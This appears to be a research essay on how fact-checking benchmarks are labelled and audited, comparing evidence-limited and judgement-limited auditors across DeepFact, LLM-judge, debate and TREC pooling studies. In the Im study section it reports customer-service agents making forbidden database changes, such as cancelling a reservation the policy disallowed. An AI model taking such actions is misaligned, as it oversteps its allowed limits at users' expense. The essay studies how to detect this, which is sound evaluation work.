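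An auditor that can search for new evidence should decide more disputes correctly, which raises *r*. But if there are only two possible verdicts and the auditor sees only disputes, the ceiling stays the same. If research had let DeepFact's experts decide all 63 disputes correctly, they would have gotten 127 claims right. To get more right, they would have had to reopen some of the 80 claims on which they agreed with A1.

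Reopening agreed claims puts correct answers at risk. Let *g* be the share of shared errors that the auditor fixes and *h* the share of shared correct answers that it spoils. The accuracy becomes

*b*(1 − *h*) + *r*(*p* + *q*) + *gw*

In the experts' audit of A1, 64 answers were correct and 16 were wrong, so *g* would have to be more than four times *h*. An auditor that researched each of the 80 claims afresh and always replaced the old verdict would improve accuracy only if it was right on more than 80% of them. Across the whole set of known-answer claims, the experts working alone were right on 60.8% and A1 on 72.7%. An auditor that replaced an agreed verdict only when the new evidence was clearly stronger would spoil fewer correct answers.

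Yang and colleagues tested a model that solved each problem again instead of choosing between the agents' solutions. On GSM8K, when the majority was right, re-solving gave the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 97% for AgentAuditor. When only a minority was right, the figures were 35% and 65%. Re-solving also used about twice as much text. But the comparison left out the problems that every agent got wrong, which are the only ones where re-solving could have beaten a perfect choice among the agents' answers.

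## Is the auditor limited by evidence or by judgement?

When the experts audited A1, they decided 12 of the 63 disputes wrongly. The rationale for the right verdict may have been too weak to convince a careful reader, or the expert may have misjudged a good rationale. Better verifiers would fix the first problem, and better auditors would fix the second.

Huang and colleagues argue that agent auditors are limited by evidence rather than judgement. They base this on one comparison, between A1, the weakest of three agents, auditing A3, the strongest, and A3 auditing A1. The auditor has the same two verdicts and the same two rationales in both cases, so only the auditor changes. If judgement were the limit, A3 should have done better. The two scores were about the same, so they conclude that the agents' outputs set the limit. From this they argue more broadly that auditors consolidate a benchmark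 and only stronger verifiers expand it.

The two audits have the same *b*, *p* and *q* (defined earlier), so equal scores mean that A1 and A3 also had the same *r*, the share of disputes decided correctly. Equal scores don't show what limited *r*. If both auditors decided 75% of disputes correctly, the evidence might have been missing from the other quarter, or both might have misread a quarter of the rationales.

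The comparison may not have varied judgement much. A1 is the weakest agent at finding evidence, partly because it searches less thoroughly, but it could be nearly as good as A3 at comparing two passages already found. The argument also assumes that neither auditor ran new searches, which the paper does not specify. If they did, A1 and A3 were not working from the same evidence.

### Other ways to get a tie

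Even a substantial difference in judgement may change the headline score only slightly, because the auditor affects only the disputed claims. Suppose A1 and A3 disagreed on 40 of the 143 claims, and A3 decided 32 of the disputes correctly while A1 decided 28. That is 80% against 70%, but the difference is only four claims, or less than three points of accuracy overall. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 300 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap, or perhaps half as many if the two auditors tend to go wrong on the same ones. If the gap stayed close to zero over several hundred disputes, chance would no longer explain the tie well.

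A1 could also tie with A3 by copying it. If A1 accepted A3's verdict in every dispute and A3 always kept its own, both audits would match A3's solo accuracy. DeepFact rules out pure copying, because A1's audit of A3 beat that accuracy. But A1 might have kept its own verdict where it was confident and accepted A3's everywhere else. Researchers could test for this by rewriting some of A3's rationales to argue for the wrong verdict in the same style and with the same confidence. An auditor that weighs evidence would reject many more of the rewritten rationales than of the originals, while a deferential one would accept both at similar rates.

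An auditor that always picked "unsupported" would also produce a tie. If half the disputed claims were true, it would be right only half the time, while an auditor that weighed the evidence would keep most of its accuracy.

The planted errors may also be easy to recognise once someone quotes the source. In the Duolingo example, if A3 quotes the study's line about motivation and age, almost any reader can see that the altered sentence is wrong. Evidence is the limit for claims like this, and Huang and colleagues are right about them. Ordinary disputes can be harder to settle, for instance when two credible papers conflict or a sentence slightly overstates a finding. If A1 and A3 tied on planted errors but A3 did better on ordinary disputes, the inference would hold only for planted errors.

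A stricter test is to ask the auditor what is wrong with the claim. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban (a constructed language), with experts' notes on the errors. A model has to say whether a solution is flawed and then identify the same flaw as the expert. One subset contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify the errors. An auditor that accepted such an argument in DeepFact would assign the right label but record a false rationale.

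### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

People who oversee AI systems may already use the partly deferential strategy. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. The result had seemed to show that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

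On the factual exam questions, however, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and his co-authors suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. The reanalysis can't prove this, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. On questions about long stories, which nobody had time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference.

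An overseer that answers the questions it knows and defers to the model on the rest can outscore either one working alone, without weighing any evidence. Suppose the overseer knows the answer to 30% of two-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 65%. The model is right 80% of the time, both on the questions the overseer knows and on the others. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%. If a better model gets all of the overseer's known questions right, the overseer adds nothing, however many of the other answers are wrong. An agent auditor that worked this way would look useful with today's verifiers but stop helping as they improved.

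The same team also tested whether research helps people to judge a model's answer. They gave 106 people 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list got 73% correct, the group without it got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%.

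Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. An auditor could make the same mistake with a rationale by treating the absence of a rebuttal as support. But the participants were laypeople working in specialised fields, and many may never have reached the decisive passage, so the experiment can't distinguish poor judgement from a failure to find the evidence.

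### Changing the judge and the file separately

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) comes closer to separating the limits of evidence from those of judgement. The study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop and can change database records. A written policy specifies which changes they may make. Im and a second annotator labelled 120 of these conversations, and three OpenAI models then judged the full transcripts, with and without the policy.

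In 11 conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made at all. In one, it cancelled a flight reservation the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The agreement figures below concern whether the agent handled the request correctly, and I weighted them to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study.

| Judge | Policy shown | Agreement with human labels | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
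|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

When all three models judged the same transcripts without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators 13 points more often than GPT-4.1 mini did, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. Judgement was therefore clearly a limit for the smaller model. GPT-4.1 did no better than GPT-4.1 mini, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that there was room to improve. The tie between A1 and A3 therefore doesn't rule out room for improvement there either.

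A judge would need the policy to recognise a forbidden change, yet providing it made almost no difference to the two older models. GPT-5.6 Sol became stricter with the policy. It caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right, and its overall agreement with the annotators fell by almost 16 points.

That strictness would have looked like an improvement on DeepFact's known-answer claims. Suppose a judge rejected false claims at the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol failed conversations with a wrong decision about changing the database, and passed true claims at the rate at which it passed fully correct conversations. On 120 false claims and 23 true ones, the judge would score about 67% without the policy and 85% with it. The tasks are different, but the calculation shows how a harmful change can look like an 18-point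 gain when most of the test claims are false.

Im also tried a simple rule that uses no language model. It compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. The rule agreed with the annotators 76.6% of the time, slightly more often than the best judge, though the difference was not significant. Knowing whether a change was needed therefore helped about as much as using a much stronger model, but the rule gets that fact from the benchmark's answer key. A judge with the policy has to work it out from the text, which the models did badly.

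These judges also had a harder job than DeepFact's auditors in one respect, because nobody pointed them to the clause that mattered. A challenger's rationale would do that and might make the same policy much more useful. The sample is also small, with only 11 forbidden changes and models from a single company.

In one incident in the study, the only problem was a shortage of evidence. Im had added a checker, running on GPT-4.1 mini, to review each change before the agent made it. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly citing a lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. The confirmation was at character 950. The rejections were reasonable given the text the checker received, and a more capable model would have lacked the same fact.

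### Six judges on a plateau

If evidence is the limit, judges of very different ability should level off at about the same score when they see the same material. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found such a plateau. Its 3,808 synthetic office tasks, such as managing contracts, require an agent to call several software tools in the right order. Six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier models, marked the agents' plans for choice of tools, inputs, order and coverage of the request. The researchers measured how closely these marks matched those of a rule-based scorer that had the correct plan.

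Verma and colleagues report that all six judges scored between 77% and 82% on the hardest requests when they did not have the correct plan. They call this a ceiling that a larger judge can't overcome. Their detailed results show that the level depends on which agent produced the plans.

| Agent that wrote the plans | Lowest-scoring judge | Highest-scoring judge |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0% | 73.3% |
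| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% |

Averaged over the five agents, the six judges' scores range from 77.9% to 79.7%. The agents' averages range from about 71% to 84%, so the scores depended far more on which agent was marked than on which judge marked it. This is the best support outside DeepFact for the idea that a better judge adds little when the material stays the same.

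Judges can also converge because they share a default. The prompt made full marks the default when there was no correct plan to compare with, and judges that rarely depart from full marks will score alike whatever their ability. To test this, the researchers changed the default to half marks. The judges' average rose by 5.6 points on SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B's, but by no more than one point on those of the other three agents. The default therefore explains part of the plateau for weak agents but much less of it for strong ones.

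Judgement stopped making much difference only among judges that were already fairly capable. A seventh judge, Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade text, scored only about 60% on the same hard requests.

Showing the judges the correct plan raised scores for some, but on average it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. If these two judges had lacked only evidence, their scores should have risen. Verma and colleagues think they stuck too closely to the plan they were shown and penalised different plans that would have worked.

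They then gave Gemini a plan from an unrelated task, labelled as correct. On hard requests, Gemini scored 78.9% with either plan and 84.6% with none. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, but a judge that relied on the reference's content should have done much worse with the wrong plan. The result fits better with a judge that becomes harsher whenever it has a reference to compare with, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it had the policy.

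### Quotations and arguments

A rationale contains evidence, such as a quotation from a paper, and an argument about what the evidence shows. Experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, help to separate the effects of evidence and argument. In earlier work, including experiments from 2024, debate helped judges who could see only the passages of the source text that debaters quoted. According to a summary by Elasky and Nakasako, the advantage disappeared when the judge had the full text. This fits the view that evidence limits the auditor, since debate helped judges only when it showed them text they couldn't otherwise see.

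Elasky and Nakasako's own experiments used programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with no hidden text. The debater and judge were GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano, or a similar pair of Qwen models. The judge saw the proposed answers alone, with a debate, or with speeches from advisers who did not respond to each other. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well with the answers alone.

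Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both answers were wrong. On the programming tasks, the GPT-5 judge recognised that both were wrong 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after the separate speeches. Two confident debaters answering each other's objections seem to have convinced it that one of them must be right. In DeepFact, two conflicting verdicts can't both be wrong, so an auditor can't make this error. It could still record a bad rationale if both sides argued badly.

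Elasky and Nakasako conclude that the judge is limited by its ability rather than by the information it receives. Their experiments show this for arguments but not for evidence in general. Unlike a speech about a program, which only gives the judge more to read, the output of a test run would give it a new fact.

One of their results also shows that better rationales can make the same judge more accurate, at least on some hard problems. In one format for the visual puzzles, the judge saw a single proposed answer and a debate between its author and a critic. When the researchers had each GPT-5 debater write four speeches and kept the highest-scoring one, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, even though the proposed answers had not changed. Selecting speeches did not give debate this advantage on the easier programming tasks.

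### When nothing is missing from the file

Some questions contain everything needed to answer them, so any mistake is one of judgement. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses questions of this kind to test judges on 350 pairs of answers, covering difficult problems in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is right and the other contains a subtle error. GPT-4o wrote both, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. Each judge sees every pair once in each order and gets no credit if it contradicts itself.

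GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. It is an old model, and the pairs were especially hard for it because they came from questions it had answered inconsistently, so its score is no guide to how current models would do. But the experiment shows that a judge can fail to choose the right answer even when it has both answers and a fully specified problem.

Tan and colleagues expected this because a model that can't reliably solve a problem should also struggle to recognise the right solution. Their reasoning applies less to checking claims against the literature, where much of the difficulty is finding the right paper. A model that would never have found a paper may easily understand a sentence quoted from it.

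For questions about what is worth doing, there may be no such sentence to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the correct answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which they were strongly confident in their judgement and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

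The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. People and models had read the same proposals, so the gap comes from what each brought to the reading, such as experience of which projects tend to fail. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents, so progress on those tests had not carried over to this kind of judgement.

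With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's 60% is not clearly different from guessing. The comparison also favours people, because the benchmark keeps cases on which researchers were likely to agree. Researchers who agree can still be wrong, since the proposal they preferred might have turned out worse.

Another objection, from a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE*, was that both the researchers and Fable 5 might have done better with more time and a chance to look up earlier work. The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, by the reader's estimate, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. Some of the researchers' disagreements did arise simply because one of them had misread the proposal.

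Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such pairs, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question. This is a mistake in judging what matters, and more evidence about the proposals might not correct it.

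DeepFact's claims fall between these extremes. Checking the source settles whether a statistic was misquoted, but deciding whether a report "overstates" a finding, or whether two conflicting studies are equally credible, takes judgement even when every paper is available. Huang and colleagues' inference is therefore plausible for the planted errors but much weaker for the disputes that would remain in a mature benchmark, because the easily settled ones would be resolved first.

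### An experiment that would decide it

To find out which limit applies, researchers could have several auditors decide the same disputes with different amounts of evidence. The auditors might be GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a current frontier model and a human specialist, none of whom had taken part in the dispute. Each would work from one of several packets:

- **Verdicts only:** the two verdicts, with no reasons.
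- **Rationales:** the verdicts and the written case for each, as in DeepFact.
- **Sources:** the rationales and the full text of every source they cite.
- **Complete evidence:** all of this, plus every other relevant passage that the researchers can find.
- **Padding:** the rationales and a similar amount of irrelevant text, to show whether an auditor becomes harsher merely because it has more to read.

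The invented figures below show the share of disputes that two auditors might decide correctly under each explanation.

| | Rationales | Sources | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If evidence is the limit** | | | |
| Weaker auditor | 70% | 82% | 95% |
| Stronger auditor | 71% | 83% | 96% |
| **If judgement is the limit** | | | |
| Weaker auditor | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| Stronger auditor | 82% | 83% | 85% |

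DeepFact has results for two auditors in the "rationales" column only. A tie there could mean that both auditors are limited by evidence, or that both have equally poor judgement and would stay near 70% however much evidence they received. Distinguishing these cases requires results in the other columns. Those results could also be mixed, with complete evidence helping the stronger auditor much more than the weaker one.

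An auditor that did almost as well with the verdicts-only packet as it did when given reasons would be relying on a shortcut, either its own knowledge or a habit such as choosing "unsupported". The test would also need equal numbers of true and false claims, and should separate planted errors from ordinary disputes. Auditors should not know which agent wrote which rationale, and should have to quote the passage they based their decision on.

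Researchers can easily provide complete evidence for a planted error, because they know which words they changed and what the source says. For ordinary claims, specialists would have to search the literature, and even then "complete" would only mean everything anyone had found.

The agents would cost little to run, so the main expense would be the specialists' time. Three agents deciding 300 disputes with each of the five packets would make 4,500 decisions. DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 costs an estimated $1.16 per claim, mostly because it reads so many documents. At that price, the decisions would cost about $5,200 in total, but an auditor that reads only two rationales should cost much less.

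Huang and colleagues could also publish a breakdown of the audits they have already run, like the one for the experts' audit of A1. It would show whether A1 and A3 made the same decisions or reached similar scores in different ways.

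## What do stronger verifiers add to a benchmark?

An auditor can settle a dispute only after someone has raised it. A stronger verifier may dispute labels that weaker verifiers accepted and cite evidence those verifiers never opened. Huang and colleagues built one such verifier, DeepFact-Eval, and used it as the challenger in the last two rounds of expert auditing.

### Reading past the snippet

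Many automatic fact-checkers split a sentence into small facts, search the web for each one, and compare it with the short snippets that the search engine returns. This works for a date of birth, but sentences in research reports rarely match a single passage. For example, one report included the claim that exact-match scoring, which accepts an answer only if it uses the expected words, becomes less suitable as answers get longer. DeepFact-Eval labelled it supported by combining papers that used exact matching for short answers with papers in which word-overlap scores tracked human judgements of long answers poorly.

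DeepFact-Eval handles a claim in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence refers to.
2. It plans up to five web searches that cover different parts of the literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a smaller model summarises each one.
4. It puts detailed questions to each document, asking for facts that the claim depends on and the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it plans more searches. Otherwise it returns a verdict and a rationale.

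In the experiments, the agent could go through this cycle at most twice and keep up to 40 sources. Huang and colleagues credit the detailed questions with much of its advantage. For instance, a summary of the Duolingo study might mention only that grit predicted better listening scores. To answer a question about whether motivation and age also mattered, the agent would go back to the text, where it could catch the planted error.

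The table compares DeepFact-Eval with other verifiers on the 621 test claims. All of them ran on GPT-4.1 except the last.

| Verifier | How it checks | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Snippets | 52.5% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | Snippets | 55.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | Snippets | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | Snippets | 58.5% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents (A1) | Research agent | 68.8% | $0.62 |
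| GPT-Researcher | Research agent | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Detailed questions | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval (A2) | Detailed questions | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 (A3) | Detailed questions | 87.2% | Not given |

Roughly 60% of the test claims are supported, so a checker that passed every claim unread would slightly outscore the best snippet-based system. The snippet-based systems reject too many supported claims. SAFE passed only 41% of them, and Huang and colleagues explain that such systems often answer "unsupported" when a search finds nothing. *CompareDR* (2026), another group's benchmark for research reports, tries to prevent this mistake. It instructs its fact-checking model not to use snippets as proof and not to treat a failure to obtain a document as a factual error, and it lets the model answer that it has insufficient material.

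GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake. It passed 99% of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it passed were unsupported, because it accepted sources that were on the same topic but didn't support the claim. A larger search budget raised its cost to 28 cents per claim and lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%. The cheap version of DeepFact-Eval, which checks ten related claims together, did better and cost less.

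The search method also mattered more than the model. When both used GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval beat SmolAgents by almost 15 points, whereas switching DeepFact-Eval to GPT-5 added fewer than 4. The exact margins warrant some caution because A1, A2 and A3 all helped revise the labels Huang and colleagues used to score them.

DeepFact-Eval can still pass a false claim when the cited paper misdescribes an earlier study. One report claimed that some researchers had proposed training dedicated reward models (models that predict how people would rate an answer) to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval opened the cited paper, accurately quoted a sentence that attributed such a model to an earlier study, and passed the claim. The human expert checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a reward model.

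### What the later challengers corrected

The experts audited A1, then A2, then A3, each time starting from the labels left by the previous round. The counts below are derived from the published accuracies on the 143 known-answer claims.

| Stage | Accuracy | Correct claims (derived) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 87 | |
| After auditing A1 | 80.4% | 115 | 28 |
| After auditing A2 | 85.3% | 122 | 7 |
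| After auditing A3 | 90.9% | 130 | 8 |

Most of the improvement came from the weakest challenger, which had the most errors left to find. But A1 and the experts were both wrong on 16 claims, so choosing perfectly between their first answers would have given only 127 correct verdicts. The final benchmark has 130, so at least three of its correct verdicts matched neither first answer.

Huang and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it is the clearest evidence in their results that the benchmark expanded. After the first round, 28 labels were wrong, made up of the 16 shared errors and 12 disputes that the experts had decided wrongly. By the end, 13 were wrong. The later rounds therefore corrected at least 3 of the shared errors, and could have corrected as many as 15 if they left the misjudged disputes alone. A breakdown of the later rounds like the one for A1 would give the actual number.

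The stronger verifiers may not account for all of the improvement, because the experts reviewed the same claims in every round. They had more time to think, knew the reports better, and from the second round on had to write a rationale when they changed a label. An expert could have noticed an earlier mistake without help from A2 or A3.

The first round provides weak evidence against this explanation, because the experts corrected none of the 16 errors they shared with A1. A second look without a challenge apparently achieved nothing, though the experts may not have looked at those claims again. A control group could help distinguish the two explanations by auditing A1 three times, with fresh answers each time, while another group audited A1, A2 and A3. If the control group also got past 127, repetition would be enough to explain the result.

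### Auditing only some of the disputes

Huang and colleagues replayed the audits of A2 and A3 as well, keeping the experts' decisions on only a random share of the disputes.

| Share of disputes audited | After A1 | After A2 | After A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three quarters of the disputes left the benchmark 7 points behind full auditing after the first round but 1.4 points behind after the third. The researchers conclude that the share audited mainly affects how fast the benchmark improves early on.

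This is because a wrong label that escapes one audit will usually be challenged again in the next round. If every challenger disputes it, its chance of escaping all three rounds is 42% when the experts decide a quarter of the disputes, 12.5% (0.5³) when they decide half, and below 2% when they decide three quarters. Applying these chances to the full improvement of 30.1 points gives predicted final accuracies of 78.2%, 87.1% and 90.4%. The replay's accuracies were slightly lower each time, by no more than 2 points, as one would expect if some challengers missed some of the errors.

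Most skipped disputes are therefore only delayed, provided that more challengers follow. When only a quarter of disputes were audited, the benchmark was still almost 15 points behind after three rounds, which is too few to tell whether it would catch up.

The final level depends more on the challengers. In a replay where the experts audited three quarters of the disputes from all three agents, they ended with 128 correct claims, one more than perfect auditing of A1 alone could have produced. The problem of repetition remains, however, because the replay used decisions by experts who had seen every earlier challenge. People who had audited fewer disputes would have known the material less well.

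### Better evidence for the same claims

Expanding a benchmark can mean adding evidence and correct verdicts for its existing items, or adding new items. DeepFact does only the first, keeping the same 944 claims from 20 reports throughout its audits. Even perfect labels would cover only the topics of those reports.

A challenger submits a rationale only when it disputes the label, so the benchmark gains new evidence only for disputed labels. Suppose an expert labels a claim correctly using a press summary, and A3 reaches the same verdict from the full trial report. A3's better evidence never enters the benchmark, and the next challenger has to overcome only the press summary. Accepting better rationales for unchanged verdicts would fix this, but the auditor would have much more to read.

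Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on other researchers' benchmarks, including SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts. SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The paired abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also mentions a rare mutation that appeared to raise the risk. DeepFact-Eval labeled the claim false, citing the wider genetics literature, and an expert agreed.

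DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of the 188 SciFact labels tested. In 12 of these cases, the abstract did not support the recorded label. Experts then compared the evidence for the verdict and the label in the other 17, without knowing which evidence was for which. They favored DeepFact-Eval's verdict in 4 cases and SciFact's label in 6, and could not settle 7.

From these results, Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, rather than the 84.6% it scored against the original labels. The estimate counts all 12 cases of poor support in DeepFact-Eval's favour, although a label with weak evidence can still be correct. Counting all 12 against DeepFact-Eval would give about 88%. DeepFact-Eval clearly found errors in SciFact, but probably not as many as the 94.7% estimate implies.

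Some labels are right at first but go out of date. SciFact also labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. That fits a 2011 study. DeepFact-Eval disputed the label, citing newer research that included a 2024 study, which followed patients for longer and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The 2024 study measured a broader outcome that includes high blood pressure, so its finding doesn't directly refute a claim about serious events. An auditor would have to notice that difference before accepting the challenge.

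A verifier with access to current sources can at least raise such questions. *DREAM* (2026) describes a similar advantage for evaluating whole research reports. In controlled tests, its evaluator, a tool-calling agent, was more sensitive to outdated and incorrect information than existing benchmarks were.

### Documents that no system retrieved

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long relied on the systems under test to find the evidence. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that began in 1992, builds collections of documents and search topics, and records which documents are relevant to each topic. Human assessors cannot read half a million documents for each of 50 topics, so the organisers use a method called pooling. They merge the top results from many systems, and the assessors judge only those documents for relevance. Any document outside the pool counts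 as irrelevant.

A relevant document that no system retrieved is like a wrong label that no verifier disputed, because the judge sees neither. A later system that finds the document gets no credit for it. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) warns that old collections may therefore make new techniques look worse than they are and lead researchers to abandon good ideas.

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, especially for topics that had a lot of them, but that comparisons between systems still seemed reliable. In one test, Zobel removed the relevant documents that only one system had contributed, then rescored that system as if it had never taken part. On average, scores changed by only 0.5% in one TREC collection and 2.2% in another.

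A collection from 2005 did much worse on a similar test. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a pool built from about a million news articles, using the top 55 results from each of 50 varied runs, where a run is one system's set of results. One run took its search terms from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other run found. Without them, its score would have been 23% lower.

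Buckley and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the collection. As collections grow, documents that contain the words of the topic's title fill the pool and crowd out relevant documents that use other words. Even 50 varied runs did not prevent this. Verifiers could similarly miss evidence if they all send obvious queries to the same search engine, and a verifier that searched differently might find it.

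That run's overall score was only slightly above the median, so the most useful contributor to a benchmark doesn't have to be one of the best performers on it. This is a problem for DeepFact because, to save money, Huang and colleagues plan to start an audit only when a new challenger is more accurate than the current benchmark on the known-answer claims, which now means beating 90.9%. GPT-Researcher and the snippet-based checkers could not challenge any labels because none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on those claims.

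The rule spares auditors many bad proposals, but it would also exclude a mediocre verifier with one unusual strength, such as searching clinical-trial registries. Auditing a small random sample of such a verifier's disputes would show whether it contributes anything new. The replay suggests that sampling loses little if later rounds follow.

Pools can also remain very reliable. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) ran three neural search systems on a TREC collection built in 1999, before such systems existed. They pooled the results with those of two newer keyword searches and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors then judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents.

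Only 158 of them, about 4%, were relevant. Adding these judgements hardly changed the ranking of the 134 runs. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was above 0.99, where 1 means identical. The original judgements were therefore fair to systems that had not contributed to them.

Voorhees and colleagues credit the expensive original pool. It combined the top 100 results from 71 varied runs, and assessors judged 86,830 documents. Some runs involved people searching by hand, and these contributed most of the relevant documents that only one participant found. The neural systems were also not especially good, with the best ranking around 50th, well behind the best automatic run from 1999. A stronger modern system might have found more.

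DeepFact's audited labels come from a much narrower base of one specialist per report and three challengers, two of which used the same search method. The 1999 collection is therefore weak evidence that DeepFact's labels will be fair to very different verifiers.

A check that doesn't depend on the participating systems would help. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) compared judgements of pooled documents with judgements of a random sample and found that the two sets ranked systems somewhat differently. The equivalent in DeepFact would be to pick undisputed claims at random and have specialists research them afresh. The known-answer claims already provide such a check, since their verdicts don't depend on any verifier, but most of them contain planted errors. A random sample would give an estimate of how many ordinary errors nobody has disputed.

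### Benchmarks that add new questions

Better verifiers can't keep a benchmark useful forever if its questions stay the same. Once most systems get nearly every item right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, however accurate its labels are. Huang and colleagues list several projects that add or replace items. RealTime QA adds questions about recent events, often every week. Dynabench collects examples that target the weaknesses of current models, and LiveDRBench turns existing reasoning problems into new research questions.

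Adding new items takes a lot of expert time when only specialists can label them. In DeepFact, the initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time on the test set, and the three rounds of auditing took the other 34.5%. Experts would have to do the initial labelling for every new claim unless agents did it.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) have models do most of the work. Eight models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The seven models that hadn't written a given question then each tried to answer it, which produced 2,464 answers.

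The researchers had no trusted answer key, so they counted an answer as correct if no critic could point to a specific error in it, such as a faulty step or a counterexample. To stop models from writing impossible or ambiguous questions, they kept a question only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all seven rivals and nobody showed that the question was defective. That model then had to accept each rival's answer or identify a mistake in it. A panel of other models ruled on each alleged mistake, and when the panel was not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or PhD decided. The human work took about 90 hours.

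The resulting ranking of the eight models was close to their ranking on AIME 2025, a human-written mathematics competition (the correlation was 0.85). The models that wrote the hardest valid questions were not always the ones that answered best (the correlation was 0.69), so skill at answering is an imperfect guide to which models could extend a benchmark.

The critics missed some errors. Marro and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism, and had another model check whether they were compatible. About 4% of the pairs (160 of 3,779) were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those was presumably wrong. This check can't catch a mistake that both models made.

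A later team could run stronger critics on the same 352 questions and catch more of the errors. This would expand the benchmark in the way DeepFact does, while adding new questions would extend it to new material. The method can do both, but it depends on errors that a critic can point to, which are common in mathematics. A research claim, however, is often unsupported because no adequate source exists, and no single passage can prove that.

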